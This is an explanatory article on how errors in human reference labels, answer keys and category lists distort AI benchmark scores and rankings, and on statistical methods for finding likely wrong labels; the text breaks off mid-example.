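# When a Model's Errors Turn Out to Be Errors in the Human Reference

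## What the reference is and what a disagreement can mean

Researchers usually measure an AI model by giving it items that people have already answered and counting how often the model's answers match. The people's answers are the reference, which may be a set of labels on photographs, the answer key to an exam, a file of diagnoses or a scientific classification. The reference answer for a single item is called its label. A benchmark is a collection of items and labels that researchers share to compare models.

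A mismatch between a model's answer and the reference is often the model's mistake, but the reference can also be at fault. Standard scoring counts both cases against the model. People made the reference under limits of time, money and knowledge, and some of their answers are wrong, arguable, or right only by the standards of the year they were written. These entries did little harm when models made far more mistakes than annotators. Once a model fails on few items, defective entries can make up a large part of the remaining failures and shift scores and rankings.

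### How people make references

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and recorded where the items came from. Benchmark makers wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused items from an existing benchmark for 42.6%, drew on human exams and other existing sources for 38.2%, and generated items with a language model for 31.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because only a third of the benchmarks had a single source.

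The best-known crowd labels belong to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose 1,000-category version has long been the usual test of image recognition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that ImageNet's makers took category names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and searched for them on image search engines. They then paid workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm which of the results for, say, "whippet" contained a whippet. They included a picture if a convincing majority confirmed it. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors.

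Twelve years later, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images, which came from the same procedure. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from more than one category.

The procedure probably explains much of the gap between five in 1,500 and one in eight. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that workers only accepted or rejected a label that the search query had already fixed, without knowing what the other 999 categories were. A worker who sees a terrier under the name of one breed, and doesn't know that the list holds 23 more terrier breeds, will tend to say yes. So will someone who later checks the same picture under the same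 heading. Volkov and colleagues traced one ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The animal is a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to a non-expert. Some of their 12% may also reflect a changed standard, since they revised category definitions as they went.

Expert answer keys cost more per item and cover harder material. For *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science problems, independent specialists read each question with its answer and worked solution, and the makers discarded the question if writer and reviewer could not agree. For *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting visual material from the life sciences, a second and often a third expert answered each question without seeing the original answer, which took them 16 minutes on average. Answering blind is a stricter and better check because a reviewer who sees a plausible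 solution can repeat its mistakes.

Expertise alone has not been enough to make a reference reliable. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a recheck of the whole set, accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Errors in a public key can spread to benchmarks built on it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found mistakes from GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) unchanged in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of one question. MMLU-Pro's makers had themselves noticed faults in the older MMLU and re-annotated part of it, but errors from the original survived, according to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Faults can also spread when no items are copied. ImageNetV2 used new photographs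 but kept ImageNet's category list and closely followed its procedure, so it inherited ImageNet's structural problems.

### Diagnoses and the "gold standard"

In medicine the label is often a diagnosis based on tests that have their own error rates. *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing clinical AI, notes that labels can be uncertain because of imperfect tests, incomplete follow-up, disagreement between raters and later changes in medical knowledge. It adds that a model can look accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces the underdiagnosis in the labels.

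Dentistry has unusually good data on how well human readings of images match the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them, the label was either a human reading of the same image the model received or came from a source they could not establish. Such readings are a poor measure of the disease. In a small series of teeth from cadavers, where examiners could inspect the tissue itself, a single X-ray view revealed only 16 to 27% of the lesions, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. Two specialists who independently read 1,717 X-rays disagreed on 22% of the teeth. One commercial system had a sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) of 92.3% against readers of the same image and 47.9% against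 three-dimensional scans. The first figure measures agreement with dentists looking at an X-ray, though most people would take it for the share of disease found.

Doctors commonly use "gold standard" for the test they judge other tests against, and outsiders are likely to take the phrase to mean "perfect". It alludes to the monetary gold standard, a fixed point that people agree to measure by. Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, complained about the variant "golden standard" and linked the confusion to Olympic medals. For some conditions only an autopsy gives certainty, so the standard is the best test that doctors can reasonably carry out on a living patient, and it changes when a better one arrives.

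Usage varies, though. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, define the "clinical reference standard" as the best available method and reserve "gold standard" for one free of error. By that stricter definition, medicine has few gold standards, if any. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that researchers often assume an error-free reference anyway, and that this assumption can raise or lower a new test's measured accuracy. Machine-learning researchers encourage the same assumption when they call their labels "ground truth".

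### Ontologies

Someone has to decide which labels exist before anyone can label an item. An ontology is a set of categories and their relations, maintained by experts, such as a classification of diseases, a scheme for describing what proteins do, or a list of the skills in school mathematics. ImageNet uses WordNet as its ontology. Russakovsky and colleagues chose their 1,000 categories so that none was a broader term for another, which rules out having both "dog" and "whippet".

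That rule cannot guarantee that two categories look different. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are both on the list, and Volkov and colleagues count them as equivalent. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already found categories that separate essentially identical groups of images. Relabelling individual photographs cannot fix this fault, because neither label is better than the other.

### Five causes of a mismatch

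In an invented example, a photo of a white mushroom in short grass has the label "mushroom". A simple program compares the model's answer with the label, letter by letter. In the first case, the model answers "golf ball". Each later case changes one detail of the first.

| Cause | Detail changed | Label | Model's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | None | mushroom | golf ball | The item is sound and the model misread it |
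| Grader error | The model's answer | mushroom | mushrooms | The program rejects a right answer over one letter |
| Reference error | The photo, which now shows a golf ball | mushroom | golf ball | The label is wrong |
| Ambiguous item | The photo, which now shows a mushroom beside a golf ball | mushroom | golf ball | Either answer is defensible |
| Outdated category | The category list, now one from the days when biologists counted fungi as plants | plant | fungus | The label was right under the old list and is wrong under the present one |

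A model error, a reference error and an ambiguous item all look the same in the results file. If the label is "mushroom" and the model answers "golf ball", the answer gets no point in any of the three cases, and somebody has to look at the photo to tell which one it is.

Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which can lead a grader to reject a correct answer because of its format. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a scorer that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". A more elaborate scorer can fail in the same way. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from Yale, describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The key had (√6/18)P and the model gave P/(3√6). The two are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom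 of the model's fraction by √6 shows, but the model got zero.

The mix of causes depends a lot on the benchmark. Ansari and colleagues examined questions that one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had apparently failed on every attempt. On two benchmarks with rule-based scorers, the main cause was scorer error. On a third, UGPhysics, where a language model helps with the scoring, 18 of 22 apparent failures came from a defective question or answer key, three from the scorer and one from GPT-5.6-Sol.

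Their scheme has three causes and includes ambiguity among the defects of the benchmark. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* separates ambiguous questions from wrong answer keys. This finer division is useful because the remedies differ. A wrong label needs replacing, while an ambiguous item needs a clearer question or a longer list of accepted answers, or removal if neither is possible. Neither scheme has a separate place for labels based on outdated categories, which can't be fixed until the list of categories is revised. Brain tumour labels can have this problem because the official tumour types have changed more than once.

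A reference error also does not make the model right. If the photo shows a golf ball, the label is "mushroom" and the model answers "egg", both the label and the model are wrong. This is common. On ImageNet photographs that show a listed object but whose original label was rejected in relabelling, the models that Volkov and colleagues tested were right only about 29 to 46% of the time. They also mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o disagreed with their own trained annotators on a set of difficult images. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half the cases and had been right all along in the other half, so a disagreement is little more than a reason to look again.

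Agreement can mislead as well. If a photo shows a golf ball but the label and the model's answer are both "mushroom", this shared error counts as a correct answer and nothing draws attention to it.

### When no single label is in dispute

Besides giving an answer that differs from the label, a model can group items internally in a way that differs from the experts' categories. During training, it learns to turn each item into a long list of numbers, called a learned representation, and items it handles alike tend to get similar numbers. Researchers can use a clustering program to group items with similar numbers, then compare those groups with the experts' categories.

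Suppose every photo labelled "mushroom" shows a mushroom and the model names each one correctly. The model's internal representations of these photos might still form two clusters, one for mushrooms growing in woods and one for mushrooms lying on plates. The model's grouping would then have a division that the ontology lacks, even though no label is wrong. It is a separate and usually harder problem to determine whether that division reflects a difference between the mushrooms or only between their backgrounds.

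Karbasi, Karbasi and Pottie (2026), in *Embedding-Based Educational Taxonomies*, took 32,792 school mathematics questions that an existing scheme sorts into 162 skills. They used a language model to turn the text of each question into numbers, then used a program to group the questions into 300 clusters. The clusters were fairly pure, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 means that each cluster holds questions from a single skill. But skills were split across clusters, and the score was 0.717 on the matching scale, where 1 means that each skill sits inside one cluster.

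Replacing the experts' skills with the new clusters improved a program that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, from 0.737 to 0.784 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The higher figure is inflated because it is the best of 96 variants, but with the larger of the two language models, every variant beat the experts' scheme. Karbasi and colleagues cannot tell whether the splits reflect the mathematics, recurring wording or just the larger number of groups. Better prediction does not settle this, since questions from the same template may be about equally hard for reasons unrelated to the skill.

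The expert labels also had a weakness. In a second, smaller dataset, where clusters and skills matched less well, the largest "skill" was a placeholder called "noskill", which covered 142 of 638 questions.

Measured agreement with a reference also depends on how one reads the model's internals. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the internals of a language model, OLMo-2 7B, with moral foundations theory, a scheme from psychology that divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Clusters formed without the theory's labels hardly matched its categories, with agreement peaking at 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Yet small classifiers trained with the labels separated the same categories almost perfectly from the same internals, so the model encoded the distinctions even though its internals did not cluster by them. The clusters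 were also faint, which makes the low agreement poor evidence that the model has a different moral scheme of its own.

### The order of work

Dealing with suspect references takes several steps, and their order matters. Evaluators first measure how far wrong references distort scores and rankings. They then look for entries that are likely to be wrong, because rechecking every entry is rarely practical. Next, reviewers decide for each disagreement which side is wrong and on what evidence. Evaluators then check the review itself for bias, since reviewers who examine only disagreements miss the errors that the model and the reference share. It is safe to revise the labels, or the classification if the categories are at fault, only after these steps.

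## What wrong references do to scores and rankings

When a label is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, and a model that makes the same mistake as the annotators gains one. The effect on a model's score therefore depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the model tends to make mistakes on the same items.

### The score formula

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". The model gives the true answer on a share *a* of the items, and the reference is wrong on a share *e*. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the reference is right or wrong.

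The model gets a point in two situations. Either the model and the reference are both right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the items, or both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e of them. With only two answers available, two wrong answers always match. So:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%, because it is marked wrong on every item with a wrong label. A model that is truly right 98% of the time scores 92.2%, and one that is right 94% of the time scores 88.7%.

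Writing the formula as *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*) makes it easier to compare models. Each point of true difference between two models shrinks to 1 − 2*e* points, so the four-point gap in the example becomes about 3.5 points. The better model still ranks first, as it would at any error rate below 50%. An evaluator who knows *e* can also calculate the true accuracy from a measured score *m*, using (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

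When there are many possible answers, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong reference, so the measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e). The better model in the example then scores 92.1% instead of 92.2%, and the models are again ranked in the correct order.

### When the model and the reference make the same mistakes

The ranking of models is safe only if their errors are independent of the annotators' errors, which is often a poor assumption. Annotators and models may find the same photographs hard, and a model trained on labels from similar annotators can learn their labeling habits.

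A model that is truly right 94% of the time scores 100% if its mistakes are exactly the reference's mistakes, six points more than a perfect model. In general, a 94% model in this example scores 88% plus twice the share of items that it and the reference both get wrong, so its score can be anywhere from 88% to 100%. It needs to share only a little over a third of its mistakes with the reference to overtake a 98% model whose mistakes are independent of the reference's.

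On one task in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a benchmark on applied mathematics, the reference value for a speed came from a published paper and was wrong. Two models matched it and scored 100%, while twelve models with the correct value scored 49.82%.

Shared mistakes can also come from a habit, such as leaving out a keyword. In the BIRD benchmark, systems turn English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 100 BIRD questions at random, found that 48 needed correction, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. In several reference queries, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the keyword that keeps duplicates out of a count. On two of these questions, the system CHESS lost the point for a correct count, while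 SFT CodeS-15B left out the same keyword and got the point.

The scores show that independence fails on BIRD. With 48 of 100 items defective, a perfect system should score only about 52% if it never matches a faulty query by accident. CHESS scored 62% on the uncorrected sample, which implies that it matched some faulty queries. Some of these matches are probably harmless, because a faulty query can return the right result on a particular database. Jin and colleagues had to add records to the databases for six questions so that wrong queries would stop passing.

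### The chance that the reference is wrong

In a two-choice task, a disagreement means that exactly one side is wrong. The reference is wrong and the model right on ea of the items, and the reverse is true on (1 − e)(1 − a) of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the reference is the wrong side of a disagreement is:

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The table applies this to a reference with 5% wrong labels.

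| True accuracy of the model | Measured accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 items | Of these, reference wrong | Chance that the reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 97% | 92.3% | 77 | 48.5 | 63% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 59 | 49.5 | 84% |

The better model exposes only a few more wrong labels than the weaker one. The chance that a disagreement is the reference's error rises mainly because the model's own mistakes, which make up most disagreements at 70% accuracy, nearly disappear. When the model is exactly as accurate as the reference, either is equally likely to be wrong. Once the model is more accurate, a typical "failure" is more likely to be the reference's error than the model's.

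This applies to the disagreements as a group, so it can't show whether the model or the reference is wrong in any single case. Even for the 97% model, more than a third of the disagreements are the model's own mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models already scored close to the maximum and inspected every question that at least one of several models had missed. On most of these benchmarks, more than half of the model failures came from wrong labels or badly written questions.

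Some of the remaining errors were real failures, including some on easy questions. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested failed to identify "it" as the coffee. Developers had been retiring benchmarks at scores of around 90 to 95% because they thought only label noise was left, which would have hidden such failures.

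On four of the benchmarks, including the school maths set GSM8K, the share of defective questions was larger than the reported error rate of leading models, so the models must have matched the answer key on some defective questions. A badly written question may still suggest the answer its writer had in mind, or a model may have seen the answer in training.

### The 2021 study of ten datasets

Much of the current concern about wrong labels in test sets goes back to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm called confident learning picked out labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each suspect item, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if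 fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the label errors the algorithm suspected. Confirmed errors averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (doodles). In the ImageNet validation set, workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%.

These are minimum figures, because nobody had checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, 16% of those also had a label problem, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. In more than half of these unflagged problem cases, however, the image showed both the labelled object and the alternative, so the item was ambiguous rather than mislabelled. Without such images the estimate falls to roughly 9%, close to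 the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in their later relabelling.

When Northcutt and colleagues removed the wrong labels from the ImageNet validation set, the ranking of 34 models stayed largely the same. It changed dramatically only when they compared the models on the mislabelled images alone.

This comparison used images on which the workers had agreed on a different label. A large network called NASNet ranked first against the original, wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. A high score on labels that are all wrong only shows that a model reproduces the annotators' mistakes, and the larger networks generally did this more often.

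The most quoted result is that ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images "increases by just 6%". Northcutt and colleagues raised the prevalence by removing more and more correctly labelled images from the test set at random, and calculated how the models would score on the rest. They kept all 1,428 images for which at least three of the five workers agreed on a new label, and added no label errors. They did not retrain the networks, and used the corrected labels to compare them throughout.

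The 1,428 mislabelled images initially made up 2.9% of the set. The two networks score equally when that share reaches about 9%, so the "6%" is an increase of six percentage points, which triples the share. Reaching that share requires removing about 70% of the correctly labelled images.

If *N* is the share of originally mislabelled images, a model's overall accuracy is *N* times its accuracy on those images plus (1 − *N*) times its accuracy on the others. ResNet-50 does better on the correctly labelled images and ResNet-18 on the mislabelled ones, so ResNet-18 ranks higher when *N* is large enough.

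The result is a warning about noisier datasets and doesn't show that ImageNet's published ranking was wrong. It applies to a noisier dataset only if that dataset has more of the same kind of error. A ResNet-50 supplied the alternative labels that workers approved for the 1,428 images, which may favour networks that resemble it. A companion result on the image set CIFAR-10, where the small VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19, rests on only 18 mislabelled images. Northcutt and colleagues leave open why the larger networks did worse. These networks may have learned systematic errors from the training labels, or their designers may have tuned them to the faulty test set.

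### When rankings change and when only scores do

Later audits have found both stable and reshuffled rankings, depending mainly on whether the errors affect all models alike. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, makes this point about a leaderboard that doubled the cost of some runs. This changed the comparison, whereas doubling every cost would only have rescaled the axis.

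Liu's clearest case is a grader error. On a benchmark for airline customer service, a general-purpose agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps) trailed a purpose-built one by 13 points across nine models. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way. It ran on 98% of the purpose-built agent's conversations and 51% of the general agent's, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the conversations, the two agents tied.

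Wrong labels can be just as uneven. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, using yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled POPE's 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the "no" labels. The wrong "yes" labels were often due to annotators mistaking a similar object for the one in question, such as a scooter for a motorcycle. *RePOPE* corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous items.

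The faulty labels had favoured models that readily answer "yes". The models were ranked by F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, originally ranked first of 17 models, while InternVL2.5-78B, which did so for 44%, ranked 12th. After the correction, the 26B model was 10th and the 78B model second. The 78B model's apparent misses fell from 254 to 78, because in most of the original cases the object was absent or its presence was debatable. The two models had started only 1.4 points apart, so a small change in scores could reverse their order.

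On BIRD, the corrections by Jin and colleagues raised the scores of 12 systems and lowered those of four. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL dropped from second to 11th. GSR's score rose slightly, but it fell from fourth to 13th because other systems gained more. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

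A sample of 100 questions is small, but before correction it ranked the systems much as the full set of 1,534 did, with a correlation of 0.85. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change. Some of it may come from revised wording, since Jin and colleagues corrected 19 questions as well as many of the answers. The clearer questions may have helped some systems more than others.

In other studies, corrections have mostly left the order of models unchanged. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, corrections raised the scores of three leading models on all six benchmarks and changed their order on two. On those two, the experts had reviewed only questions that one of the three models had failed. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, includes a small check in which people corrected an automatic judge's mistakes on 50 images from five models. The corrections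 swapped only one pair of adjacent models in the ranking.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a program to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major problems in 25.7% of them. Leaving out the flagged tasks changed model rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The rise in scores is weak evidence that those tasks were faulty, since removing any group of tasks that models mostly fail raises the average.

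### How close is too close

Rankings change most easily where scores are close together. This is partly because a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions, and some models are lucky with the sample even when every label is correct. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that on Tau2 Airline, a customer-service benchmark, five of the seven models belong in the leading group after allowing for luck. If correcting the labels makes two neighbouring models swap places, the change may therefore mean very little.

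In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) calculated how large a lead on BIRD must be to hold despite the benchmark's wrong labels. They used several language models to flag suspect queries, then adjusted the count for the flagging system's misses and false alarms. This adjustment generalizes the method of working backwards from a measured score to a true one. They estimated that 37% of the 1,534 reference queries, about 564, were wrong, with a plausible range of 30 to 43%. Earlier audits of BIRD and a similar benchmark had reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because auditors disagree about what counts as an error.

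Correcting one query can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, if one system gains the point and the other loses it. Zhou and colleagues assumed that all 564 corrections have this maximum effect, each in a random direction. The gap then has a standard deviation of 2√564/1,534, or about 3.1 percentage points. A lead must therefore exceed 5.09 points to be reliable at the 95% level. The top system on the BIRD development set does not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

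The threshold is only a rough guide. It is too strict to the extent that similar systems gain and lose the same points, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It can also be too lenient, because corrections may not affect scores at random. Many will lower the score of a system that shares the annotators' habits.

BIRD's official ranking uses a separate test set with hidden labels, which outsiders can't check. Zhou and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of its quality by comparing how the top 30 systems rank on the test set and the development set. They expected an agreement of about 0.41 if the hidden labels were clean, on a scale where 1 means the same order, but found 0.664. The hidden labels may contain the same kinds of error as the development labels, so that the same systems gain from the same mistakes on both sets. The development ranking may also be less noisy than they had calculated,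 and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

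## Finding the labels that are probably wrong

Evaluators usually rank the labels in a reference by how suspect they look and have reviewers start at the top. A good ranking has high precision, meaning most of the labels it flags are wrong, and high recall, meaning it flags most of the wrong labels. Precision is fairly easy to estimate because reviewers check the flagged labels anyway. Recall also depends on errors that nobody flagged, so few studies can report it.

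The methods differ mainly in what they need. Confident learning needs one classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that the evaluator can train on the labels. A search for unanimous disagreement needs only the answers of several finished models. Item response theory works best with answers from dozens of models, both weak and strong.

### Confident learning

A classifier gives every category a probability, and a low probability for the given label suggests that the label may be wrong. The threshold for suspicion depends on the category, because classifiers are more confident about some categories than others. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to account for this, which the 2021 study of ten datasets used to find possible label errors.

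The evaluator first splits the data into parts, four in the original experiments. The classifier trains on three parts and estimates probabilities for the items in the fourth. The evaluator repeats this until every item has probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it. Otherwise, a classifier might memorise a wrong label during training and then repeat it with high confidence.

Each category then gets a threshold, which is the average probability of that category among the items that carry its label. If n_j items have the label j, and p_j(x) is the probability of category j for item x, the threshold is:

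t_j = (sum of p_j(x) over the items labelled j) / n_j

An item counts as a likely member of category j if p_j(x) is at least t_j. If an item reaches several thresholds, the method assigns it to the most probable of those categories. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out, which helps with photographs that show none of the categories.

Suppose that the only categories are dog and fox, with thresholds of 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for fox:

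| Photo | Given label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Likely true category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | fox | Suspect |
| B | fox | 0.7 | 0.3 | none | Left out |
| C | dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | dog | Label stands |

Confident learning flags only A, whereas trusting the classifier's top choice would flag both A and B. The classifier gives photos labelled fox an average fox score of 0.6, so A's 0.7 is high. It gives photos labelled dog an average dog score of 0.8, so B's 0.7 is rather low and weak grounds for overruling its label.

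The method puts the results in a table with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true category. Photo A adds one to the cell for "labelled dog, probably fox". Because the method leaves some items out, it scales each row up to the full number of items with that label. If 100 photos have the label "dog" and the method counts 72 as dogs, counts 8 as foxes and leaves out 20, the scaled estimate is 90 dogs and 10 foxes. The evaluator can review either the eight photos counted as foxes or the ten photos for which the probability of fox exceeds that of dog by the most.

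A large number in one cell can also point to a fault in the category list. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet images of missiles were labeled "projectile", which they describe as the broader category. ImageNet's makers had tried to exclude pairs in which one category contains the other. Northcutt and colleagues also found two separate categories for the same kind of swimsuit, the maillot.

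Confident learning assumes that every item has exactly one true label, and that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the true category. Under this assumption, a photo of a leopard can be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a blurry photo of a leopard is no more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than a sharp one. The original paper proves that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the classifier's probabilities are not too far off and each label is more common in its own category than in any other.

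Real references break these conditions. A photo of a mushroom beside a golf ball has no single true label. If annotators call nearly every sidewinder a horned viper, a classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same, and the wrong labels look normal. This may partly explain why crowd workers confirmed only about half of the suspected errors in the ten datasets.

Another group of methods tracks a classifier during training. A wrong label usually conflicts with what the classifier learns from similar items, so it tends to take longer to fit. Land and Bikel point out that most methods for finding annotation errors use such training signals or the uncertainty of predictions, often from several classifiers, and therefore require that a classifier can be trained. A typical language-model benchmark has only a test set, and the models evaluated on it are already trained, so evaluators have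 little to work with except the answers.

### Unanimous disagreement with the key

If many models miss the key on a question and also agree with each other on a different answer, the key may well be wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On 160 questions, no model matched the key, but on many of these the models' answers were spread over several options. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option against the key. Six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Bradley calls such cases exceptional and notes that the key is usually right.

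In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested the same signal on stronger models (described in EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). They gave 5,406 questions from the older MMLU to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

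MMLU-Redux, the expert re-annotation that came with *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had already found the key wrong in 34 of these conflicts. Yue and Vance found another 29 wrong keys among the remaining 35 and left six questions unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, so the precision is at least 91% even if the key is right in the other six.

The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the second the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

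One disputed question is about the purchase of an entertainment system imported from China. According to the answer key, US net exports and output both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and output stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

Yue and Vance could also estimate recall, because MMLU-Redux supplied a list of 85 keys already known to be wrong. All 12 models agreed on an answer other than the key for only 34 of these, so unanimity would have missed 51 errors, or 60%. It misses an error whenever even one model matches the faulty key or picks a third option. If evaluators remove only the unanimous conflicts, a test set may still contain most of its wrong keys.

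Looser rules flag more questions, but a larger share of the flags are false. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares models on medical questions and uses a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend the published key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

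| Group of questions | Number audited | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed it | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models solved it (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The flags cover ambiguous and outdated questions as well as wrong keys, and clinicians have not yet reviewed them. The zero in the last row is weak evidence that those keys are correct, since an auditor that shares a mistake with the twelve models would not flag it. Still, the gap between 61% and 13% suggests that a key is much more worth checking when every model fails the question than when the best models disagree.

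The other 39% of the questions that all twelve missed may simply be hard, but such failures can have other causes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, went back to the original exam papers to recheck every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One of them listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model had not received.

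### Item response theory

Counting votes gives weak and strong models equal weight. But a miss by the strongest models is a reason to suspect the key, while a miss by the weakest is little evidence against it. Test designers have long dealt with a similar problem in exams for people. Item response theory uses a table of who answered what correctly to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's properties. Land and Bikel used it to look for wrong keys, with models as the test-takers.

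In the version they used, the probability that a model matches the key is:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability. The other four parameters belong to the question:

- *b* is the difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between *c* and *d*.
- *a* is the discrimination, which sets how sharply P changes around that ability.
- *c* is the floor, the probability for a very weak model. It is about 0.25 if such a model guesses among four options.
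- *d* is the ceiling, the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1, however difficult the question is. Difficulty shifts the curve to the right, so that only strong models do well, but P still rises with ability. If the key is wrong, P falls as ability rises. Weak models that guess match the wrong key about a quarter of the time, while strong models pick the right answer and so almost never match the key, which puts the curve's ceiling close to 0, below its floor.

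The estimates of all four parameters were not reliable enough to find wrong labels by looking for low ceilings. For one mislabelled question, the fitting program returned a ceiling of 0.73, but starting it from a different point produced a falling curve that fit better. Most estimated ceilings were also almost exactly 1, so they were little help in ranking the questions.

Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and let the program choose the other three parameters each time. They then compared how probable the models' actual results were under the two curves:

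Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the models. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better, so the key is suspect.

An invented example shows why this distinguishes a wrong answer key from a hard question. Forty weak and forty strong models answer three questions with four options each.

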